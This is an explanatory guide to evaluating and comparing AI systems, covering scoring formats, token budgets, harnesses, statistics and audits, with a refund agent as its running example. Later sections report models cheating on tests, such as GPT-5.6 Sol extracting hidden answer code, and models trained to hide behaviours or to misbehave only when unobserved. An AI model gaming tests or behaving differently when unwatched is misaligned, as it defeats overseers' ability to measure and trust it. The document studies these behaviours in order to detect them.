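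Suppose a refund model is about to write "The answer is A", where A means approve. For the first token, it gives "The" a probability of 98%, "A" 0.5% and "B" 0.9%. The harness compares only the probabilities of the two letters, so it records B. A tokeniser can cause a similar error because "A" with a space before it is often a different token from "A" without one.

In the experiment's tests of other models, scores from written answers and from letter probabilities with a chat template differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction would work for all models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* does not isolate the causes, but suggests differences in templates, in how tokenisers treat the letters and in the training that turns a model into an assistant. Testers can catch the worst cases by reading a few replies from each model before the full run to see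 where the answer appears.

The order of solved examples in a prompt can also affect scores. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B scored between 35.8% and 69.8% on MMLU depending on the order of the same five examples. The experiment covered only five orders of one set, so the usual effect may be smaller. A tester who gives two systems the same examples in the same order could still happen to choose an order that suits one of them better.

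### Extracting the answer

Written answers move the difficulty to the program that extracts the decision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* applied three extraction rules to the same 1,319 replies by Qwen3-8B to school mathematics problems:

- Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.4%.
- Taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. Some replies gave their final value somewhere else.
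- Looking for phrases such as "the answer is", or an equals sign near the end, gave 54.6%. This rule often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

Taking the last number in a reply as the answer worked best here but could easily fail elsewhere. If a refund system writes "I have approved $80 under our 30-day policy", the rule returns 30 instead of 80. A system that puts the amount at the end of its letters would score better for the same decisions. An auditor should check the extraction rule against hand-labelled replies, including some from every system. Having systems give the decision in a separate field avoids much of this problem.

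### Why diffusion models have only a bound

Scoring by probability is even harder for a diffusion model, because the model can fill in the same text in many orders and the probability it gives the text depends on all of them. If the model fills in one token at a time, a text of ten tokens has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Suppose a model fills in the two words "refund approved" in random order. It gives the text a probability of 0.40 if it starts with the left word and 0.16 if it starts with the right. The true probability is the average, 0.28, and its natural logarithm is −1.27. For long texts, researchers cannot calculate that average exactly, so they average the logarithms of the probabilities from a sample of orders instead. Here the average logarithm is −1.37, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25. An average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average,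 so on average the method gives a lower bound on the true value. The more the model's predictions depend on the order, the further the bound falls below the true value.

In practice, a tester hides a random share *t* of the tokens, checks how well the model predicts them from the rest, and repeats this for many values of *t* between 0 and 1:

−log *p*(*x*) ≤ average of (1/*t*) × Σ −log *p*(*x*ₖ | visible tokens)

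The sum runs over the hidden tokens *x*ₖ. The result is an upper limit on the diffusion model's bits per byte, so it can show that the model predicts text better than a transformer, but not that it predicts worse. If a transformer scores 0.72 and the diffusion model's limit is 0.70, the diffusion model is better, apart from sampling error. If the limit is 0.75, either model could be better.

A diffusion model's training loss may not bound its likelihood. Xue, Rout and colleagues (*dQwen3.5*, 2026) converted four Qwen3.5 models into diffusion models using a loss without the factor 1/*t*, and they caution that its value does not directly bound the likelihood. An auditor can't convert this loss into bits per byte.

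The problem disappears when the answer is a single token, because a single hidden position can be filled in only one order. Xue and colleagues scored MMLU this way, and their results for three existing diffusion models were within 2 points of the developers' published figures.

### How decoding settings change a diffusion model's score

For longer answers, testers usually have a diffusion model generate text, which involves settings that other models don't have. The tester must choose how many masked positions to start with, how many to fill in at each step and how to select them. Filling in several tokens at once is faster but tends to lower accuracy. The tester can also let the model fill in any position, or make it finish one block of text before starting the next. Xue and colleagues found that this choice made little difference when the model filled in one token per step.

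All the diffusion models generated text under the same scheme. Each model started with 1,024 masked positions and filled in one token per step, always at the position where it was most confident. Under this scheme, Dream-7B solved 44.5% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, compared with a published 57.9%, a difference of 22 problems.

The published run had generated 512 tokens with some randomness, and a separate program had cleaned up the code before scoring. These conditions all changed at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The median difference across 18 comparisons was much smaller, at about 2 points. LLaDA-8B's developers had used settings close to the common scheme, and none of its four scores moved by more than 1.9 points.

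The choice of figure for Dream-7B determines whether diffusion appears to help or hurt. Dream-7B's developers made it from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, which solved 55.5% of the problems in the tests by Xue and colleagues. Their score for Dream-7B is 11 points lower than that, while the published score is 2 points higher. The second comparison isn't fair, though, because the clean-up program might have raised the transformer's score as well.

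### One format for all, or each model's own

Xue and colleagues used the same format for every model. This keeps the developers' tuning out of the comparison, and it suits a shop whose software accepts replies in only one form. But like a fixed tool format, it may suit some models better than others. When they replaced the usual markers in another programming test with a plain code block, scores changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points. They describe the overall picture as broadly unchanged, but the diffusion model CoDA moved from 0.4 points behind one version of dQwen3.5-2B to 2.6 points ahead.

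Testing each model in its recommended format shows what the system can do at its best and avoids absurd results such as Qwen's 21.1%. But developers have a reason to recommend whatever raises their scores, and a recommended procedure may include extra software, such as the program that cleaned up Dream-7B's code. If the shop won't run that software, the score is for a different system from the one it will use.

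A chat template is part of the system being tested, so a tester should use each chat model's own template even when the text of the request is the same for every model.

For everything else, the tester can run both formats and report the share of replies from which the harness couldn't extract a decision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also asks testers to state how they treated missing and malformed answers. Suppose two refund systems each handle 1,000 requests, first with an instruction to reply with a single word and then in their recommended formats:

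| | Correct | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, identical format | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| System B, identical format | 850 | 30 | 120 |
| System A, recommended format | 910 | 80 | 10 |
| System B, recommended format | 950 | 40 | 10 |

Judged only on the identical format, System A seems better by 5 points. But if all the unreadable replies contained correct decisions, System A would be right 94% of the time and System B 97%. The results with the recommended formats suggest that System B applies the policy better and mainly has trouble with the one-word reply. System B is the better choice for a shop that can adapt its software, and System A for one that needs the single word.

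The tester should count replies cut off by a token limit separately, since a higher limit may fix them. The tester should also keep unreadable replies in the total. If a system writes long, hedged replies mainly when a request is difficult, its accuracy on the readable replies alone will be too high, so someone should check a sample of the unreadable ones by hand.

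## Giving different systems comparable budgets and tools

Suppose a tester allows two refund systems 500 tokens per request. One writes its decision in 80 tokens. The other reasons through the policy first, runs out of tokens before reaching a decision, and fails. Both systems had the same limit, but the tester still doesn't know which applies the policy better.

The tester can give both systems equal tokens, time, money or attempts, or let each run at its best. Each choice answers a different question:

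| What the tester makes equal | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Which system decides best within a given length of text? | Tokens differ in length and price |
| Time | Which decides best before the customer stops waiting? | Speed depends on how busy the provider's servers are |
| Money | Which makes the most correct decisions for the shop's budget? | Prices change |
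| Attempts | Which succeeds most often in a given number of tries? | One try can cost far more than another |
| Nothing (each runs at its best) | What is the most each system can do? | The best setting may be too slow or expensive to use |

Whether a budget is set in tokens or money may change which model it favours. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a page by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53 on the company's index of general ability. Argon writes an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra writes 27,000, so a tight token limit would probably favour Astra. But Argon costs $1.99 per task and Astra $3.26, because Google charges less per token. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* lists output prices of $10 per million tokens for Argon and $50 for Astra.

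Google's price is introductory. When it ends, Argon will cost $3.98 per task and Astra will be cheaper, although neither model has changed. A comparison at equal cost therefore needs to state the date of the prices it uses.

### How a token limit can decide the ranking

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, measured how far a ranking depends on the token limit. They tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks: 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH-500, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question under seven limits, which doubled from 64 tokens up to 4,096. A reply that reached the limit before giving a final answer counted as wrong. The leading model changed on all three benchmarks:

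| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

On GSM8K at 256 tokens, Llama-3.3 70B was almost 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B, which scored 48.6%. Llama's score reached about 76% at 512 tokens but rose by only about a point after that. Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length before answering, rose from under 8% at 256 tokens to 91.7% at 4,096, the second-highest score at that budget.

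Some of the leads in the table mean very little. At the highest token limit on GPQA, GPT-OSS 20B was ahead of Llama-3.3 70B by two questions out of 198. At 256 and 512 tokens, Llama-3 8B came first with scores below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so its lead probably shows only that it finishes its replies sooner.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model was right under one limit and wrong under a higher one, although it finished its reply both times. They attribute these cases to overthinking, in which extra reasoning leads a model away from a correct answer, but ordinary variation between runs, which occurs even at temperature zero, seems a likelier cause. Their prompts didn't mention the limit, and a limit normally only cuts off replies that reach it, so a reply that ends within 512 tokens should be the same when the limit is 4,096.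 Differences between providers may also have contributed, since three providers served Llama-3 8B, the model with the most cases.

### Scoring unfinished replies

Even at 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. To separate weak reasoning from unfinished replies, Guedes de Souza and Panisson scored the results in three ways:

- on all questions, with unfinished replies counted as wrong;
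- on the questions that each model finished;
- on the questions that all four models finished.

Counting unfinished replies as wrong understates what a model could do with more tokens, while leaving them out overstates it because a model tends to finish the easier questions. Suppose that, with enough tokens, a refund system is right on 95% of 60 easy requests and 50% of 40 hard ones, or 77 out of 100. Under a tight limit, it finishes all the easy requests but only 10 of the hard ones, and gets 62 right. Its score is then 62% if unfinished replies count as wrong and 89% if they are left out, compared with 77% when it has enough tokens.

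Using only the questions that all four models finished gives each model the same test, but the slowest model largely determines which questions are kept. On GPQA at the highest limit, 71 of the 198 questions remained. GPT-OSS 20B answered 85.9% of these correctly, compared with 51.0% of the full set, so they were much easier than the rest. Qwen-3 32B scored 64.8% on them, even though the selection should have helped it by keeping only questions it had finished, which makes GPT-OSS 20B's lead more convincing.

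On MATH-500, the leading model depended on which questions were counted. GPT-OSS 20B came first on all questions with about 71%, while Qwen-3 32B came first with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS 20B led on the full set because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better. They may be right, but counting only the questions that all four models finished favours Qwen-3 32B here too. Only a run with a higher limit would show which model is better at these problems.

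If the shop's own software imposes a limit, the tester should keep it and count unfinished replies as failures, because the customer gets no decision. To find out what a model can do, the tester should raise the limit until unfinished replies are rare.

The tester also needs to know which tokens the limit covers. Guedes de Souza and Panisson left out dedicated reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 because a token limit may restrict their visible output without restricting their hidden reasoning. Two systems with the same token limit could then have very different budgets.

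### Limits that look like a lack of ability

A tight token limit can make a model seem unable to do a task. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) re-examines a claim from an earlier version of the same study that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally inaccessible". The study asked models to describe the structure of a prompt in JSON, a machine-readable data format. Sarkar then sent one prompt to 11 models twice, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight returned invalid JSON under the lower limit but valid JSON under the higher one.

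All eight wrote some reasoning before they answered. Of the three models that succeeded both times, two wrote no reasoning, but the third wrote about as much as a typical model of the eight. The length of the reasoning therefore explains only part of the pattern. Because the experiment used a single prompt, it also can't show how often such failures happen.

The original study set no token limit, so a token limit did not cause the problem there. Sarkar suspects a 60-second timeout in the testing software, which recorded any slower reply as a connection failure. One model in the follow-up, Nemotron 3 Ultra, needed 77.7 seconds to produce a valid answer. The provider had withdrawn the original DeepSeek and Zhipu models by the time of the follow-up, so Sarkar could not confirm the cause and retracted the claim.

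An auditor can guard against both problems by recording why each reply ended. Most interfaces report whether the model stopped by itself or reached the limit, and the harness should log timeouts separately from refusals and wrong answers.

### The same model in two harnesses

The software around a model can matter more than its token limit. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that makes AI benchmarks. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players.

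ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results for one model under two set-ups. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model chooses what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. ARC Prize calls both set-ups harnesses, but managing a model's memory is a function of the scaffold.

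| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

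At every level of reasoning effort, Astra scored higher and cost less in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with low effort than with none. Since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, chance may account for some of that.

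ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between providers. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its coverage did this too. When both models are tested in the Standard harness, the improvement is 55 percentage points instead of 92.

### Whether a minimal interface is neutral

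OpenAI had objected to the official set-up before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

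OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT runs them that way. A harness that removes this reasoning probably harms such a model more than one that relies on written notes. Identical treatment can therefore put one system at a disadvantage, as can a fixed answer format that some models handle better than others. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

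The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a business that will run the model with OpenAI's memory features, while the Standard result is more useful to a researcher comparing models from different companies.

The programmers of custom software may solve part of the task themselves. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on an already known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This risk is smaller with retained reasoning and compaction, which are general features that contain no knowledge of the games.

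Comparisons between companies are harder still. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model, but ARC Prize only had time to test it at its "High" setting. Astra scored 54.8% at "high" in the Standard harness, though two companies' "high" settings may not involve similar amounts of reasoning. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's own harness. If independent testers confirmed that score on the same games, most of the gap between the two models would depend on the software around them.

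Tools raise the same problem. In another set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and the model built a maze solver and other programs for individual games. The people who played the games for comparison had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. In the refund case, one agent might have a tool that counts the days since delivery while the other has to count them itself. A shop that plans to provide the tool should give it to both agents in the test.

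Even with the same tools, a shared prompt may suit one model better than another. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, raised a fine-tuned model's score on 11 cases from 0% to 73% by changing only the prompt.

### When a system cheats

Testers who agree on the budget and tools may still disagree about which successes should count. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

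METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
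- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting those attempts as successes pushed the result far beyond the range that the tasks can measure. The ranking of models also depends on how cheating is counted. Under the standard method, Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 if cheating counted as success.

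Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 100 test requests. It decides 70 correctly, gets 20 wrong, and on the other 10 finds a file with the expected decisions and copies them. Its score is 70% if the copied decisions count as failures, 78% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. The shop should plan with 70%, since real requests don't come with an answer file. That figure may be too low, because the agent might have decided some of the 10 correctly without the file. The best solution is to remove the file and rerun those 10 requests.

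When a rerun isn't possible, the tester should choose one rule before seeing the results, apply it to every system, and report how often each system cheated. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so changing the scaffold might change a score by changing that rate. Testers will also miss some cheating, so even under the strictest rule, a system whose cheating is hard to detect will score too high.

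### A procedure for comparing two systems

A tester comparing two refund systems could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question. "Which system makes the most correct decisions for 5 cents a request?" requires a different test from "Which system can apply the policy best?"
2. Try about 50 requests with generous limits on tokens and time, then set the limits well above the longest reply. If more than about 1% of replies in the full test are still unfinished, raise the limits and run those requests again. A limit that customers will also face should stay as it is.
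3. Run each system at several levels of reasoning effort, and plot the score against the cost per request at that day's prices.
4. Run both systems in one shared scaffold, then each in the scaffold its provider recommends, with the same order records and permissions. Keep the test requests private so that nobody can build the answers into a scaffold.
5. Report both sets of results, with the limits, the tools, the share of unfinished replies and the rule for cheating. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels each one.

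Suppose the shared scaffold gives these results:

| System and effort | Correct decisions | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| System A, low | 90% | 2 cents |
| System A, high | 93% | 6 cents |
| System B, low | 87% | 1 cent |
| System B, high | 95% | 12 cents |

With 5 cents to spend on each request, the shop should choose System A at low effort. With 10 cents it should choose System A at high effort, and with 12 cents or more it can afford System B at high effort. At high effort, System B costs $6 more than System A per 100 requests and makes two more correct decisions, so each extra correct decision costs $3. That may be a good price if a typical mistake costs the shop $80.

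Now suppose System B also reaches 95% in its provider's scaffold, but for only 5 cents a request. It is then the best choice even on the smaller budget, provided the shop is willing to adopt that scaffold. If the shop has to keep its own software, it should use the results from the shared scaffold.

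## Deciding what the results support

In the shared scaffold, System B decided 95% of requests correctly and System A 93%. Before paying more for System B, the shop needs to know whether System B would keep its lead on a new set of requests. How well the test can predict this depends on how many requests the tester used and how much those requests had in common.

### How much information a test contains

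Suppose a tester writes 200 refund requests in five wordings each and scores all 1,000 decisions. A system that misapplies the 30-day limit in one wording will often misapply it in the other four, so the five results partly repeat one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results for one request are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different requests, and 1 if they always match. For *n* results in groups of *m*,

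effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, the 1,000 results carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 238, independent ones.

When each result is either right or wrong, ρ is in effect the kappa between two wordings of a request, so the tester can estimate it from the consistency test. If a system is 92% accurate and ρ is 0.8, the two wordings get different results about 3% of the time.

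The standard error of an accuracy *a* is

√(*a*(1 − *a*) / sample size)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If the tester treats the 1,000 results as independent, a score of 92% has an interval from 90.3% to 93.7%. With the effective sample size of 238, the interval runs from 88.6% to 95.4%.

Adding more wordings would hardly reduce the uncertainty about accuracy. With 20 wordings of each of the 200 requests, the 4,000 results would give only as much information as 247 independent ones, and no number of wordings could raise that figure above 250. Testing 1,000 different requests would take no more runs than testing 200 requests in five wordings each, and would give the tester about four times as much information about accuracy. The tester still needs several wordings to measure consistency, but should not count them as extra requests.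 Repeated runs of one request form groups in the same way, as do requests from a single template.

The margin of error also depends on what the tester claims. According to ExecutiveGov, a US trade news site, NIST's publication AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If a system gets the same 184 of 200 refund requests right in every run, its accuracy on those requests is 92% and further runs would add nothing. Its accuracy on refund requests in general could be anywhere from about 88% to 96%, because another 200 requests might be easier or harder. A shop needs the wider interval because it wants to know how the system will handle future requests.

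To estimate the general figure, NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which it tried on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. A simple version has the same formula as the simplest form of item response theory, but it treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how much difficulty varies across that pool. NIST found that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods, but they have to suit the data. An auditor with one system and one set of requests can get a reasonable answer without a mixed model, by using the formula for the effective sample size.

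### What a test without failures shows

A refund system that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If it fails with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. With a single failure, the tester would need about 475 trials to support the same upper limit.

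The trials have to be independent here too. If the 300 trials are 60 requests in five wordings each, failures may cluster by request, and with no failures in the data, the clustering can't be estimated. The cautious choice is to count only 60 trials, which leaves a failure rate as high as 4.9% plausible.

### Comparing two systems on the same requests

A tester who gives two systems the same requests should compare them request by request. Suppose the test has 400 requests, each written in five wordings, and a system counts as consistent on a request if it makes the same decision for all five. Each request then gives one result per system, so the tester no longer has to correct for having several wordings of the same request.

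| | B consistent | B inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent | 300 | 30 |
| A inconsistent | 18 | 52 |

System A is consistent on 330 requests (82.5%) and System B on 318 (79.5%), a difference of 3 percentage points. The 300 requests that both handled consistently and the 52 that neither did can't help to separate the systems. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 48. If the systems were equally consistent, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is

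(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0

This is below 3.84, the cut-off for a test at the 5% level, so the tester has not shown a difference. A more exact version of the test treats the 48 requests as fair coin tosses, which would split 30 to 18 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

To see how large the difference might be, the tester can calculate its standard error. If *b* requests favour A, *c* favour B and there are *N* in all,

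standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

The standard error here is 1.73 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 6.4 points. If the tester had ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 400, the interval would have run from −2.4 to 8.4 points. The paired interval is narrower because giving both systems the same requests removes much of the variation that comes from the requests.

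### Showing that two systems are close enough

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the systems are equally consistent. To show that, the tester needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter to the shop, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the margin.

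For the 400 requests, the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. The upper end exceeds the 5-point margin, so the tester hasn't shown equivalence either. The 90% interval also excludes zero, so a tester who chose between the two intervals after seeing the results could claim that A is better. The tester should therefore specify in advance, in the plan, which interval will be used for which question.

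A larger test might settle both questions. With 1,600 requests and the same proportions, 120 would favour A and 72 would favour B:

| Requests | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Difference shown | Equivalence within 5 points shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.4 to 6.4 points | 0.2 to 5.8 points | No | No |
| 1,600 | 1.3 to 4.7 points | 1.6 to 4.4 points | Yes | Yes |

The two answers in the second row don't conflict. System A would be more consistent, but by less than the margin the shop cares about. The shop has to choose that margin, since 5 points means 50 customers in every 1,000, which may be tolerable if it only affects the tone of a letter but not if it causes wrong payments.

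Tests of whether replies come from the same distribution have the same limitation. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares two prompts, or two models, using only their replies, much as model equality testing does. Of eight models compared with a reference model, only two differed significantly from it at the 5% level (both *p* = 0.02). The other six had *p*-values from 0.10 to 0.67. The eight were all different models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, so at most one could have been the same as the reference, and the test must have missed at least five real differences.

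### Setting the pass mark in advance

An auditor who compares two identical systems on ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Writing down the main measure and the pass mark before the first run removes the temptation to choose whichever result looks best.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, registered such a rule in advance. They needed models that clearly displayed a hidden behaviour, and had 13 candidates from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in specific ways without admitting it. One of them, for example, invents references when someone asks for sources on AI safety. A model qualified if it met two conditions:

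- It showed the behaviour in more than 50% of its replies to trigger prompts, which are prompts designed to bring the behaviour out.
- Its rate exceeded that of a control, the ordinary model Qwen3-14B, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was above 20 percentage points.

They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results and measuring how much the difference varies. Seven of the 13 models qualified.

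The control matters because ordinary models may show the same behaviour. A model trained to flatter its users could pass the first condition without being much more flattering than Qwen3-14B. The second condition also accounts for the size of the test. Suppose a model shows the behaviour on 62 of 100 trigger prompts and the control on 35 of another 100. The difference is 27 points, but its interval starts at about 14, so the model fails. With 400 prompts each and the same rates, the interval would start just above 20 and the model would pass.

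The other six models also came from AuditBench, whose creators had trained them to have hidden behaviours. They fell below the mark because those behaviours did not show up clearly enough with these prompts and this judge. Kane and colleagues used the rule to select models for an experiment, where leaving out a doubtful model does little harm. But an auditor who approved the six models because they fell below the mark would be making a serious mistake.

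For a refund system, the pass mark has to work the other way and demand evidence that errors are rare. If the shop's contract allows wrong approvals on at most 1% of requests, the auditor could require no wrong approvals in 300 requests, or at most four in 1,000. Either rule gives a system with a true rate of 1% no more than a 5% chance of passing, but they treat good systems differently:

| True rate of wrong approvals | Chance of none in 300 | Chance of at most four in 1,000 |
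|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

Under the shorter test, a system with a tenth of the permitted error rate would fail about one time in four. The longer test is fairer to good suppliers and gives the shop slightly more protection. If a system fails and the supplier asks for a second attempt, the auditor should use new requests and count both attempts, because a bad system will eventually pass with enough attempts.

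### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Even a large sample of polite requests is little evidence of how the system handles angry ones. The problem is harder if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently. It might follow the refund policy whenever a request looks artificial but apply it carelessly to real customers.

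Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured this ability in 11 open models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. Each model classified 400 items, half of which described an evaluation and half a deployment. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models' accuracy ranged from 47.5% for Qwen 2.5 3B to 77.0% for Gemma 2 2B. With 400 items, scores between about 45% and 55% are compatible with guessing, and five of the 11 models fell in that range.

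Manek also looked for the distinction between evaluation and deployment in the models' internal activity. He used 203 pairs of other prompts to find a direction in which activity differed between the two, then checked how well that direction separated the 400 items. The score is the probability that the direction ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.586 and 0.873. Llama 3.2 1B scored highest, although its written answers were only 50.8% accurate after excluding the 40% of its replies that gave no usable answer.

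A model's answers can therefore reveal less than its internal activity. But Manek took the best result from all the layers of each network, which raises the internal scores somewhat. He also cautions that a readable signal doesn't prove that the model uses it. In the Gemma family, both measures fell as the models grew, so larger models were not always more aware. All 11 models date from 2024 and have at most 32 billion weights, so the figures can't show how aware the leading models of 2026 are.

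A model may also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to act on it, by misbehaving only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. One left out obvious safety warnings, for instance, and another did only part of a long task. Five control models behaved well whether or not the prompt indicated this. The researchers then tried ten ways of provoking each model without that cue, such as writing the start of its reply for it or asking it to play another character, and collected 100 replies each time. The models with hidden behaviours misbehaved at rates indistinguishable from those of the controls.

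Suppose a refund agent had the same fault and ignored the $100 limit whenever its prompt said that decisions went straight to payment. It could pass all 10,000 test requests if every prompt said that staff would check the decision. The auditor could then claim a failure rate below 0.03%, but only for requests whose prompt said that staff would check.

A tester can look for this fault from outside by sending the same requests with and without signs of a test and applying McNemar's test to the decisions. The signs could include a line about staff reviews, an invented customer name or an obviously fake order number. Replaying real past requests and checking a sample of live decisions by hand can also help. These checks find only the triggers that the tester thinks of or that happen to occur in the sample.

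### Whether auditors need to see inside

An auditor who can't guess the trigger might look inside the model instead. Casper and colleagues consider outside testing inadequate (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024). The case for deeper access is that an auditor who has the weights can read or alter a model's internal activity, or train the model further, and so may find faults that no practical number of prompts would reveal.

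Kane and colleagues provide an example. They trained their models on examples of a suspected behaviour but allowed only a small share of the weights to change. A model that already had the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that had to learn it from scratch. To compare behaviours that differ in how learnable they are, they divided the result by what full training achieved:

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them

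They applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. The method also separated all five of their own models from the controls, and all seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B.

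The method needs examples of the behaviour, so an auditor has to suspect the behaviour first. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they tested it only on the AuditBench models that passed their filter, which were the clearest cases.

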